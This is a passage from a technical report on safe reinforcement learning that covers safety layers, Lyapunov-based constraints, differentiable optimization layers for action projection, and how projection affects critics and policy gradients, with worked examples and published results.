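The layer lowered the cost for the drone, the arm and the point robot but raised it for the legged robots. The researchers conclude that the linear model suits simple robots and becomes inaccurate when the dynamics are highly nonlinear. The arm's lower cost is less impressive given its low reward, since an arm that reaches few goals also has fewer chances to enter a danger zone.

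The data may have been at fault as well as the linear model. The researchers fitted the model to steps from the first third of training, when an ordinary TRPO agent chose the actions, whereas Dalal and colleagues had found that random actions worked best. More recent work suggests that linearity in the action need not be the main weakness. *CAPSULE* (2026) fitted a model that is linear in the action but has a separate term for drift, and on its benchmark tasks the model predicted the dynamics about as well as an unrestricted neural network. A filter based on this model substantially reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

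### Limits on a total over time

Some limits apply to a total over many steps rather than to any single step. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of limit into a separate constraint for each state, which a safety layer can then enforce. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated two-legged runner incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit, and the total may not exceed 50 in an episode of 200 steps.

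Let $d(s)$ be the cost in a state and $d_0$ the limit on the expected discounted total from the starting state $s_0$. Chow and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function* $L(s) \ge 0$, which works like a remaining budget. It has to start within the limit, $L(s_0) \le d_0$, and in every state the policy has to satisfy

$$d(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[L(s')] \le L(s)$$

The immediate cost plus the expected budget at the next state must not exceed the current budget. Applying this inequality at each successive state shows that the expected total cost from $s_0$ is at most $L(s_0)$, and therefore at most $d_0$.

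To construct the budget, the method starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already meets the limit, with an expected total cost of $D_B$. It spreads the unused part evenly over the steps:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(d_0 - D_B)$$

A second critic, $Q_d(s,a)$, estimates the total future cost of an action. The condition on $L$ then becomes a limit on how much more an action may cost than the baseline's action in the same state:

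$$Q_d(s,a) - Q_d(s,\pi_B(s)) \le \epsilon$$

Replacing the left side with its slope at the baseline action, $g_d(s)$, makes the constraint linear: $g_d(s)^\top (a - \pi_B(s)) \le \epsilon$. The closest allowed action follows as before:

$$a = \tilde a - \lambda\, g_d(s), \qquad \lambda = \left[\frac{g_d(s)^\top(\tilde a - \pi_B(s)) - \epsilon}{g_d(s)^\top g_d(s)}\right]^+$$

The derivation above gives a minus sign in front of $\lambda$. The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign, which would push the action further past the limit.

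Suppose the cost limit is 50, the baseline's expected cost is 40 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The baseline would choose (0.5, 0.4), the new policy proposes (0.8, 0.6), and $g_d = (1, 0.5)$. The proposal's estimated cost is 0.4 higher than that of the baseline's action, which exceeds $\epsilon$ by 0.3. The multiplier is 0.3 / 1.25 = 0.24, and the executed action is (0.56, 0.48). After an update, the new policy can serve as the next baseline.

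Because the critic estimates costs far into the future, this version can respond to a fast approach well before the collision. However, its estimates are harder to make than those of the single-step model, which learns from recorded sensor signals, because the critic has to predict the consequences of a policy that keeps changing. The guarantee also applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed the limit even if every estimate is exact. That may be acceptable for wear or energy use, but not for a temperature that must never pass a threshold.

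Chow and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with DDPG and PPO. The constrained quantity soon settled below its limit, while with a standard alternative that adjusts the size of a penalty during training, it kept hovering around the limit. But in a robot navigation task that limited the total energy of collisions, every method they tested ended training above the limit. They attribute this to estimation errors, randomness and perhaps too strict a limit. They still ran one of the projected policies on a real robot in an office, where it travelled 500 metres through narrow corridors and around people, and stopped in several places where it found no clear path.

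## Solving an optimization problem inside the policy network

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer applies only the largest multiplier, which can leave another limit violated. Suppose the policy proposes (1.4, 0.6) and the limits are $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and $a_1 \le 0.7$. The formula for a single limit gives multipliers of 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Applying only the larger one changes the action to (0.7, 0.6), which still violates the first limit because its components add up to 1.3.

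Correcting (0.7, 0.6) once more for the first limit gives (0.55, 0.45). This action satisfies both limits but lies 0.86 from the proposal, while the closest allowed action, (0.7, 0.3), is 0.76 away. To find the closest action, the program has to treat both limits together. An optimization layer does this by running a solver inside the policy network. It also computes how the solver's answer changes with the proposal, so that gradients can pass through it during training.

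### The forward pass

Projection under several linear limits is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G a \le h$$

Each row of the matrix $G$ and the matching entry of $h$ describe one limit. In the example, the rows of $G$ are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and $h$ is (1, 0.7). An action $a^*$ is the solution if there are multipliers $\lambda^*$ that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

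$$a^* - \tilde a + G^\top \lambda^* = 0, \qquad \lambda^*_i\,(G a^* - h)_i = 0, \qquad G a^* \le h, \qquad \lambda^* \ge 0$$

Under the first condition, the correction is a weighted sum of the rows of $G$, with the multipliers as weights. Under the second, a multiplier can be positive only if the solution reaches the corresponding limit exactly. In the example, the multipliers are 0.3 and 0.4, so the correction is 0.3 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3). These multipliers are smaller than the 0.5 and 0.7 obtained by handling each limit separately, because lowering $a_1$ helps with both limits.

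Which limits the solution will reach is unknown until the problem is solved. Most of these layers use an interior-point method, which starts with a positive multiplier $\lambda_i$ and a positive gap $s_i$ for every limit. It then solves a series of linear equations that bring each product $\lambda_i s_i$ towards zero.

### The backward pass

Unrolling computes derivatives by recording every iteration of the solver and applying the chain rule to each. *Implicit differentiation* needs only the final solution, because it differentiates the optimality conditions instead of the path the algorithm took (*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, 2026).

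If the proposal changes by a small amount $d\tilde a$, the KKT conditions must still hold, so the solution and the multipliers have to change with it:

$$da + G^\top d\lambda = d\tilde a, \qquad \lambda^*_i\,(G\,da)_i + (G a^* - h)_i\, d\lambda_i = 0$$

If a limit has a positive multiplier, the second equation reduces to $(G\,da)_i = 0$, so the action can move along the limit but not cross it. If the solution does not reach a limit, that limit's multiplier stays at zero and the limit has no effect.

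Take a milder proposal, (0.8, 0.6). Its projection is (0.6, 0.4), where only the limit on the sum applies. Solving the two equations gives

$$da = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} d\tilde a$$

Raising the first component of the proposal by 0.1 therefore changes the executed action by (0.05, −0.05). If the critic's gradient at the executed action is (1, 0), the layer passes (0.5, −0.5) back to the network, which learns to raise the first component and lower the second. With the original proposal of (1.4, 0.6), both limits bind and the executed action stays at a corner, so the layer passes back no gradient.

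### OptNet and cvxpylayers

Amos and Kolter (2017) built OptNet, a layer that solves quadratic programs, and derived its gradients with respect to every part of the problem, including the constraint parameters $G$ and $h$. A network can therefore learn constraints from data. Their network learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples without being given the rules. In an action filter, the designer supplies the constraints, so training needs only the gradient with respect to the proposed action.

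Their solver handles many small problems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). On batches, it was over 100 times faster than Gurobi and CPLEX, two standard solvers that take problems one at a time. The backward pass adds little computation because the solver has already done the slowest part of solving the linear equations, factorizing a matrix, in the forward pass.

The cvxpylayers library, which Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, accepts a wider range of problems and works with PyTorch and TensorFlow. The builder writes the problem almost as it would appear on paper:

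```
a        = Variable(2)
proposal = Parameter(2)
limits   = [a[0] + a[1] <= 1, a[0] <= 0.7]
problem  = Problem(Minimize(sum_squares(a - proposal)), limits)
layer    = CvxpyLayer(problem, parameters=[proposal], variables=[a])
```

The library translates the problem into a standard form, calls a solver and differentiates the optimality conditions. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) reports that its solver is about ten times faster than OptNet's when most entries of the constraint matrices are zero. The paper also notes that OptNet may be impractical with a moderate to large number of variables.

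### OptLayer on a robot arm

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) puts a quadratic program after the policy of a six-joint industrial arm. The action is the change in each joint angle over the next 0.1 seconds. The solver enforces 36 limits on joint positions, velocities and torques, and 20 that prevent collisions.

A rule such as "stay outside this sphere" is not linear, so the researchers limited how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. If $d$ is the distance between a part of the arm and the obstacle, the limit is

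$$\dot d \ \ge\ -\xi\, \frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m}$$

The rule applies once the distance falls below $d_M$. The part may approach at a speed of up to $\xi$ at that distance, may not approach at all at the smaller distance $d_m$, and must move away if it is any closer. Because the rate of change $\dot d$ is linear in the joint velocities, the rule can be written as a linear constraint in a quadratic program, which is rebuilt at every step.

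The researchers trained policies in simulation to reach a target near an obstacle, using TRPO for 7,000 episodes. They compared four combinations of the action the arm executed and the action the algorithm learned from.

| Executed action | Action used in the update | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
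| Corrected | Corrected | Not reached | – |
| Corrected | Proposed, with a penalty for violations, then corrected | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never collided in training when it executed corrected actions. Without the layer, it learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions. Learning from corrected actions alone failed, probably because TRPO assumes its data come from the policy, and the corrected actions were too far from what the policy would have sampled. The layer added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step.

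Pham and colleagues made the layer differentiable but left training through it to future work. All four updates stop at the proposed or corrected action and do not pass gradients through the layer, so the results support using the layer's forward pass in reinforcement learning but do not test its backward pass.

On the real arm, the policy trained without the layer knocked over a balloon on its way to a target behind it. The policy from the last row of the table, still with its layer, reached the target without knocking the balloon over. The researchers then trained a policy from scratch on the physical robot, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm did not touch the cake in six hours. This task was simpler than the simulated one because neither the target nor the cake moved. In the balloon tests, a camera located the obstacle by markers attached to it, so the camera's accuracy limited the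 layer's.

### PROF in a building and a power grid

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) presents PROF, a method that trains the policy by backpropagating through the projection layer. It uses cvxpylayers to project a plan of future actions. PROF executes the first action, then makes a new plan at the next step.

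Their first task was to heat a simulated 600 m² space. Every 15 minutes the policy sets the temperature of the heating water, between 20 and 65 °C, for each of the next 12 periods. While people are present, the room has to stay between 21.9 and 25.5 °C. A linear model predicts the room temperature $x$ from the water temperature $u$ and from the weather and occupancy $w$:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + D w_k$$

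Applying the model twice gives $x_{k+2} = A^2 x_k + AB\,u_k + B\,u_{k+1} + \dots$, where the remaining terms depend only on the forecast. Every future room temperature is therefore linear in the planned water temperatures, so each comfort limit is a linear constraint on them. The model's typical error was 0.14 °C one step ahead.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate an ordinary heating controller. They then added the projection and trained the network further with PPO over three months of winter weather, updating the policy every four days. PPO adds random noise when it samples actions, so they projected both the policy's mean action and the sampled one. They also added a loss term that encourages the network to propose actions closer to the allowed set. The table compares PROF with other controllers, including Gnu-RL, an earlier learning controller also with a model of the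 building.

| Controller | Heating demand (kW) | Predicted share of dissatisfied occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 43,709 | 9.5% |
| Gnu-RL | 34,687 | 9.6% |
| Projection, no further training | 37,938 | 8.6% |
| Projection, training without its gradient | 36,068 | 9.2% |
| PROF | 33,271 | 9.7% |

From the first days, the projection forced the building to preheat before people arrived, which the imitated controller had never done. PROF then learned to keep the room near the lower comfort limit, which explains its lower demand and slightly higher share of dissatisfied occupants. Training through the projection cut demand by 8% compared with training without its gradient, but each average varied by about 2,000 between runs, so the two ranges overlap.

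In the second task, the policy controls 21 solar installations on a simulated local grid once per second. Too much solar power raises voltages, and the operator has to discard some of the power. The allowed set keeps every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value and limits each installation's active power $p$ and reactive power $q$ by $p^2 + q^2 \le s^2$. OptNet cannot represent this circular limit because its constraints are linear, but cvxpylayers can.

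PROF kept all voltages within their limits at each of the 604,800 steps of a simulated week, starting from an untrained network. A standard local control rule exceeded the limits 22% of the time. PROF's result depends on its grid model, whose error has a known bound. Chen and colleagues tightened the voltage limits by that amount, so PROF discards more solar power than an optimizer that knows the exact physics. After one day, its performance was close to the best possible within the tightened limits.

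The researchers trained the grid policy by differentiating a known objective through the grid model, so the layer's gradient did not depend on a critic or reward estimate. Only the building experiment tests the backward pass with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Constraints the solver cannot satisfy

PROF let the room get too cold on some winter mornings, when even three hours of full heating would not have warmed it enough. In such a state, the comfort limits and the boiler's maximum cannot both be met, so the allowed set is empty. A solver may then report an error or return its last iterate, which is not guaranteed to satisfy any of the limits.

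The usual remedy is a *slack variable*, a number $s \ge 0$ by which the action may exceed a limit at a price. Suppose comfort requires water of at least 70 °C, the boiler reaches 65 °C and the policy proposes 50 °C. The layer can solve

$$\min_{u,\,s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}(u - 50)^2 + \rho\, s \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \ge 70 - s, \quad u \le 65, \quad s \ge 0$$

With a slack penalty of $\rho = 20$, the layer outputs 65 °C, the boiler's maximum, with a slack of 5. With $\rho = 10$, it outputs only 60 °C, because correcting further would add more to the objective than the reduction in slack would remove. A low penalty can also make the layer violate a limit that the boiler could meet. If comfort required 62 °C, the layer would still output 60 °C with $\rho = 10$. To prevent this, $\rho$ has to exceed the multiplier the limit would have without slack, which is 12 in this case.

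The boiler's limit has no slack variable because the boiler physically cannot exceed it. The designer has to decide which of the other limits can be relaxed. When a limit's slack is positive, the layer outputs an action that violates that limit. If it is a safety limit, the system then needs the same kind of fallback as when a mask rules out every action.

### Shape, tolerance and time

Both OptNet and cvxpylayers require a *convex* allowed set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A valve that must be either closed or at least 20% open violates this requirement, since 10% lies between the allowed settings of 0% and 20%. For cvxpylayers, the builder also has to write the problem in a form that the library can recognize as convex. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (2024) describes this form as a convex objective, constraints that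 keep a convex function below a concave one, and linear equalities. For nonconvex sets, the builder can use a convex approximation around the current state, as OptLayer does for obstacles, but the guarantee then covers only the approximation.

Solvers stop when their error falls below a tolerance, so the executed action can slightly exceed a limit. To prevent this, the designer can tighten the constraint by the tolerance, for example by replacing $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ with $a_1 + a_2 \le 0.999$ when the tolerance is 0.001. An inaccurate solution also affects training because implicit differentiation assumes that the optimality conditions hold.

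Computing time is often the main obstacle. In the grid task, one projection took 8.6 milliseconds on a laptop, and the rest of the network took 4.5. That is fast enough for a decision every second, and far faster than optimizing with the exact grid equations, which took 1.02 seconds. But training requires many projections, and a million of them take 2.4 hours at this speed. An algorithm that projects each of a million samples once when collecting it and again in each of eight passes over the data would need more than 21 hours, unless it solves many problems at once.

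### Faster layers for large batches

Two layers from 2025 reduce the computation needed for large batches. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the limits in the opening example, the layer would add a variable $z$ for the sum. One set contains the points where $z = a_1 + a_2$, and the other contains those where $a_1 \le 0.7$ and $z \le 1$. Each projection has a simple formula, and a scheme that alternates between the two converges to the projection onto their intersection. The backward pass uses implicit differentiation. After a finite number of rounds, the answer satisfies equalities exactly and inequalities approximately. The allowed set must still be convex and nonempty.

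*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) handles a wider range of constraints but does not guarantee the closest allowed action. Its layer starts from the network's output and reduces the sum of the squared constraint violations step by step until it is close to zero. From (1.4, 0.6), plain gradient descent with small steps would end near (0.70, 0.25), which is allowed but is not the projection. The method is a form of replacement as this report uses the term, although a penalty during training keeps the corrections small.

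Because the layer only needs to measure violations, it also accepts nonconvex sets. Nguyen and Donti prove that it reaches an allowed point if one exists and if the gradient of the total violation is zero only where the violation is smallest. On a set without this property, the search can get stuck at a forbidden point. Training backpropagates through the layer's unrolled iterations, and including only the first 10 of up to 50 worked about as well as including all of them. When training ignored the correction, the objective on one set of convex problems ended 14% worse than the optimum, compared with 0.015% when training included 10 iterations.

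The table gives results for problems with 100 variables. The first three rows come from one benchmark and the last two from another, with different hardware and a different measure of violation, so only rows from the same benchmark are comparable.

| Layer | Whole batch | One problem at a time | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvxpylayers | 2.59 s for 1,024 problems | 12 ms | 0.00005 |
| Πnet on a CPU | 0.096 s for 1,024 | 5.2 ms | below 0.00001 |
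| Πnet on a GPU | 0.014 s for 1,024 | 6.5 ms | below 0.00001 |
| OptNet's solver | 13.7 s for 2,000 | 113 ms | below 0.000001 |
| FSNet | 0.12 s for 2,000 | 90 ms | 0.0001 |

The large speedups are for batches of problems, which matter for training. A machine in operation needs one action at a time, and for single problems Πnet is about twice as fast as cvxpylayers, while FSNet is only about 20% faster than OptNet's solver and is less exact. The experiments test both layers on optimization benchmarks and also test Πnet on motion planning for groups of vehicles. The network trains on a known objective in every experiment, so the results do not show how either layer performs with the noisy gradients of reinforcement learning.

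### Planning inside the layer

In model predictive control, a solver chooses the action itself instead of correcting a proposed one. At every step, it plans a sequence of actions that minimizes a cost under a model of the machine, and the program executes the first action. If the solver is differentiable, gradients can pass through it, so a network can learn the cost or the model while the solver enforces the limits. In *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) added these gradients to acados, an open-source solver that accepts nonlinear models and constraints and handles slack variables efficiently.

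The derivative of the solution can jump when the solution reaches a limit, and this affects projection layers too. If a layer returns the closest value to $\theta^2$ between −1 and 1, its slope is close to 2 just below $\theta = 1$ and zero just above. To smooth the jump, the acados solver can stop while each product $\lambda_i s_i$ still equals a small positive number, which keeps the solution slightly inside the limits. The gradients also require exact second derivatives of the problem. Many solvers approximate these for speed, and in one of the paper's examples a common approximation gave completely wrong gradients.

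The solver acados took 21 milliseconds to solve 128 planning problems and compute their gradients, compared with 102 for mpc.pytorch and 329 for cvxpygen, a faster relative of cvxpylayers. With tight limits on the actions, acados took 23 milliseconds, mpc.pytorch 1,793 and cvxpygen 1,239. All the solvers found the same solutions, so the comparison is about speed, not violations. Frey and colleagues also point to two 2026 studies that use their solver for learning, one on guiding an autonomous vehicle and one that combines it with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

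## What projection does to the learning signal

When a projection corrects an action, the agent gets a reward for an action it did not propose. The reward does not depend on the size of the correction, so the agent cannot learn from it whether the proposal was just outside the limit or far outside it.

### Many proposals, one executed action

In the safety layer's example, the current signal is 0.5, its sensitivity to the action is $g = (1, 0.5)$ and the limit is 1.2. The layer changes the proposal (0.8, 0.6) to (0.48, 0.44). A second proposal, (1.3, 0.85), exceeds the limit by 1.025 instead of 0.4. Its multiplier is 1.025 / 1.25 = 0.82, and the executed action is

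$$(1.3,\ 0.85) - 0.82 \times (1,\ 0.5) = (0.48,\ 0.44)$$

The projection maps every proposal of the form $(0.48, 0.44) + t\,(1, 0.5)$ with $t \ge 0$ to the same action, an effect called action aliasing. The environment receives only the projected action, so the expected reward and next-state probabilities are the same for all these proposals.

According to Markgraf and colleagues, when the allowed set is convex, the proposals that share an executed action are those in that action's *normal cone*, which contains the directions leading straight out of the set. In two dimensions, the cone is a single ray on a flat edge, as in the example, and a wedge at a corner. With the limits $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and $a_1 \le 0.7$, every proposal in the wedge at the corner (0.7, 0.3), including (1.4, 0.6) and (2, 0.5), is executed as (0.7, 0.3).

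### What remains of the gradient

When the policy gradient passes through the projection, the program multiplies the critic's slope by a matrix of derivatives, as in an optimization layer. For the single limit in this example, the matrix is

$$M = I - \frac{g\, g^\top}{g^\top g} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is −2 times the first, so the matrix has rank one. It keeps the component of the critic's gradient along the boundary and maps any gradient parallel to $g$ to (0, 0).

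This matters only when the slope points back into the allowed set. With a slope of (1, 0.5), the value would rise if the action could go further past the limit, but the filter would cancel any such move, so nothing is lost. With a slope of (−1, −0.5), a better action lies inside the allowed set, but the policy gets stuck. Moving the proposal from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.55) brings it closer to the set but leaves the executed action at (0.48, 0.44). The reward would not change until the proposal had covered the whole distance of 0.36 to the boundary, and a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes.

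Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the matrix for several limits and for curved ones:

$$M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top$$

The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the binding limits. In the example, $N$ is the single column $(1, -2)/\sqrt{5}$. For linear limits, $H$ is the identity, so $M = N N^\top$. Each independent binding limit removes one direction, so a six-joint arm with two such limits has four directions left, and a corner in two dimensions has none.

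For curved limits, $H$ also contains the curvature, which can weaken the surviving part of the gradient. Suppose the allowed set is a disc of radius 1, like the limit on active and reactive power in a solar installation. For a proposal of (3, 0), the executed action is (1, 0) and the formula gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The part of the gradient along the edge shrinks to a third. The further out the proposal lies, the less the executed action turns when the proposal moves sideways.

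Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. Their simplest example is a network with one output that must not be negative. Projection replaces negative outputs with zero, just as a rectified linear unit (ReLU) does, so its slope is zero for every negative output. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's proposals are likely to lie far from the allowed set.

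A zero gradient in one state need not be permanent, because updates from other states change the shared weights and may move the proposed action back inside the feasible set. But if the gradient is zero across much of the state space, most samples contribute nothing to the update and learning is slow.

### Leaving the derivative out

A program can also project the action but ignore the projection when computing the policy gradient, using the critic's slope at the executed action without multiplying by $M$. Gros and colleagues show that this generally biases the gradient.

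Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$, currently 1.5, and proposes the action $\theta$ in each of two equally common states. In the first state, the limit is 1 and the critic's slope at the executed action is 3. In the second, there is no limit and the slope is −1. Raising $\theta$ has no effect in the first state and lowers the value in the second, so the correct gradient is the average of 0 and −1, or −0.5. Without $M$, the program averages 3 and −1, gets 1, and raises $\theta$ when it should lower it.

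The omission can also help by accident. If the slope in the first state were −3, it would still contribute nothing to the correct gradient, while the biased gradient would push the proposal back towards the allowed set. Some remedies for the zero-gradient problem are designed to produce this inward push.

### Inside the policy or inside the environment

In the calculation with $M$, the projection is the last layer of the policy. It can instead be part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm uses only the proposed actions and the projection affects the rewards and next states. The machine receives the same actions either way, but the two versions differ in what the critic evaluates and where the gradient disappears.

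When the projection is part of the policy, the critic estimates $Q(s, a)$ only for executed actions. Its gradient at the boundary can be accurate in every direction, but multiplying by $M$ removes the component perpendicular to the boundary.

With the projection inside the environment, the critic estimates the value of proposed actions. Since (0.8, 0.6) and (1.3, 0.85) lead to the same outcome, their true values are equal, and so are the values of all proposals on the ray between and beyond them. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*. If $P(\tilde a)$ is the projection of the proposal $\tilde a$, an exact critic satisfies

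$$Q_{\text{env}}(s, \tilde a) = Q\big(s, P(\tilde a)\big), \qquad \nabla_{\tilde a}\, Q_{\text{env}} = M\, \nabla_a Q$$

The second equation follows from the chain rule. With exact critics, then, a deterministic policy gets the same gradient from both versions.

Learned critics are inexact, and their errors affect the two versions differently. The matrix $M$ comes from a formula, so it removes the same direction however well the critic has learned. In the environment version, the critic has to learn the flat region from data, and a neural network usually rounds off the sharp bend where the region begins. If the true value falls as the action approaches the limit and then stays level, the fitted value may keep falling slightly beyond the limit, which would give a proposal just outside a gradient pointing back inside. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that an imperfect critic can ease the problem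 in this way. This isn't guaranteed, because the error can equally well produce a gradient pointing outward.

They illustrated both versions on a single state of a quadrotor balancing task. They fitted critics to random actions and then moved one action for 50 steps in the direction that increased the critic's value. Without projection, the action reached the best action, which lay inside the allowed set. With projection in the environment, it stopped outside the set, and its projection was not the best allowed action. With projection in the policy, it moved only parallel to the boundary and also did not reach the best action.

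The result was different in a navigation task with an obstacle between the robot and its goal, where the best allowed action lies on the boundary. The proposal in the environment version settled directly outside that action, so the filter would correct it to the best action, while the proposal in the policy version got stuck at a corner of the allowed set. Aliasing therefore harms the environment version most when the best action lies well inside the limits. In full training runs with deterministic policies, the environment version usually did better unless the researchers added a remedy.

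The environment version is also simpler to build because it works with an unmodified learning algorithm and any solver, while the policy version needs a differentiable projection.

### Equal optimal values

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value in every state is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both versions, the policy proposes an action, the filter projects it, and the environment returns a reward and a new state, so a given set of weights produces the same behaviour. The environment version can also reproduce any policy that uses only allowed actions, because the filter leaves those actions unchanged.

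The proof assumes a convex allowed set, so that each proposal has only one closest allowed action. It covers optimal policies but does not show that training finds one. With deep networks and continuous actions, training rarely finds an optimal policy, and different gradients can lead to different local optima.

The theorem also doesn't determine what an optimal policy proposes. If (0.48, 0.44) is the best allowed action, a policy that proposes (1.3, 0.85) is just as good as one that proposes (0.48, 0.44), as long as the filter is running. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used soft actor-critic (SAC) to train three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles, with a filter that prevented collisions. SAC trains a stochastic policy by differentiating a critic with respect to the action. When the researchers removed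 the filter after training, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

The researchers explain that aliasing makes the critic overvalue unsafe proposals. These values are wrong only when the filter is off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with and without several kinds of filter and concluded that training with a filter always risks making the agent dependent on it. A builder who plans to keep the filter can accept this dependence, but a high return in training is not evidence that the network has learned the limits.

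### Why Q-learning should not project its answer

One way to add a filter to Q-learning is to project the action with the highest estimated value onto the allowed set. Gros and colleagues show that this can give a poor action even if the value estimates are correct.

Suppose the limit is $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and the value is

$$Q(a) = -(a_1 - 1)^2 - 9\,(a_2 - 1)^2$$

The best action overall is (1, 1), with a value of 0. The closest allowed action is (0.5, 0.5), with a value of −2.5, but the allowed action (0.1, 0.9) has a higher value of −0.9. Projection minimizes a distance that weights both components equally, although an error in the second lowers the value nine times as much as an equal error in the first.

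As in discrete Q-learning, no data correct the estimates for forbidden actions, so the highest estimate may also be an extrapolation error.

The fix is to search for the best allowed action both when the agent acts and when it computes its learning target. This is the continuous counterpart of masking both the choice and the target. Gros and colleagues prove that it gives the best policy that respects the limits, provided the value estimates are correct for all allowed actions. SARSA, a variant that learns from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one, needs no change to its target.

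Searching for the allowed action with the highest estimated value is harder than projection, because a neural network's value estimate can have many peaks, while projection onto a convex set has one solution that a solver can find reliably. Gros and colleagues point to a version in which a predictive controller both represents the value function and enforces the limits.

### Random policies and the probability of the proposed action

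A stochastic policy still learns something when its mean action is forbidden, because some of its samples fall within the limits. Suppose an action $a$ has one component with an upper limit of 1, and its value is $-a$, so lower actions are better. If the policy is Gaussian with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 84% of its proposals exceed the limit, and the filter changes each of them to exactly 1.

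A deterministic policy that proposed 1.5 would receive no gradient. The Gaussian policy's gradient with respect to its mean is −0.16, the negative of the probability that it proposes an allowed action, so training lowers the mean. The gradient weakens as the mean moves further outside the allowed range, and at a mean of 2 it is −0.02.

To compute this gradient, the program needs the logarithm of a probability, and the choice of action matters. The executed action has no ordinary probability density at the boundary, because 84% of the probability sits on a single point. In several dimensions, the filter also concentrates probability on the boundary, usually in a way that has no simple formula. Gros and colleagues prove that the program can avoid the problem by using the proposed action $\tilde a$ in the logarithm and the executed action $a$ in the advantage:

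$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a \mid s)\; A(s, a) \,\big], \qquad a = P(\tilde a)$$

Their proof has three steps:

1. Replace the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps actions slightly inside the limits. It sends different proposals to different executed actions, so the executed action has an ordinary density.
2. Write this density as the density of the proposal times a factor that accounts for stretching. For a given proposal the factor does not depend on $\theta$, so it disappears when the program differentiates the logarithm.
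3. Let the approximation approach the exact projection.

The result also follows from treating the filter as part of the environment, because $\tilde a$ is then the policy's action and the ordinary policy gradient theorem applies. Both arguments require the filter to stay fixed while $\theta$ changes. Gros and colleagues demonstrated the formula only on a small simulated system with a linear policy, but the proof does not depend on the type of policy.

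Using the executed action in the Gaussian formula instead of the proposed one gives a wrong gradient. If every action returned 1, no proposal would be better than another, so the average update should be zero. It is zero with proposed actions, but with executed actions every clipped sample appears to lie below the mean, and the average update to the mean is −2.17.

Subtracting an accurate state value removes most of this error, but a small inaccuracy brings it back. In the example where lower actions are better, the faulty gradient is −0.07 with an exact state value, less than half the correct size. If the critic's estimate is 0.1 too high, the faulty gradient becomes +0.15 and training raises the mean, away from the allowed set. The correct formula still gives −0.16 on average. In the OptLayer experiments, this bias may have contributed to the failure of the robot arm that learned from corrected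 actions alone.

### When the two placements give identical updates

The formula with the proposed action leads to a second result by Markgraf and colleagues. For random policies with a critic that estimates only the value of states, putting the projection in the policy or in the environment makes no difference to training. Such algorithms estimate the advantage from the prediction errors

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

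This expression contains no action, and the other factor in the gradient, the logarithm, contains the proposed action in both versions. If both versions start with the same weights and use the same random draws, their first updates are equal, which leaves their weights equal. The same reasoning applies to every later update.

The lemma covers algorithms that follow the plain policy gradient, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C). The same reasoning should apply to PPO, which Markgraf and colleagues did not analyse, because its clipped objective uses only the advantage and the probability of the proposed action. It does not apply to SAC, whose critic takes an action as input.

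Projection can still cause aliasing, where different proposals become the same executed action. For example, proposals of 1.1 and 2.5 both become 1 and earn the same reward, but they pull the policy's mean in opposite directions because their factors in the gradient are −1.6 and +4. These differences average out over many samples but add noise to the gradient estimate.

Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, reduced the noise for actions with simple upper and lower bounds by replacing the log density of each proposal beyond a bound with the log of the total probability beyond that bound. In the example, every clipped proposal then contributes the same factor, 0.58, the average of the original factors. They proved that the gradient stays correct on average and that its variance does not increase, provided the policy draws each component independently. When they estimated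 the gradient 10,000 times on a simple test problem, the averages of the two methods were nearly equal. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the proof to more kinds of policy and gives a stronger bound on the variance.

### Which action to store

The proofs determine which action each part of the program needs:

| Learning method | The critic learns from | The policy update uses |
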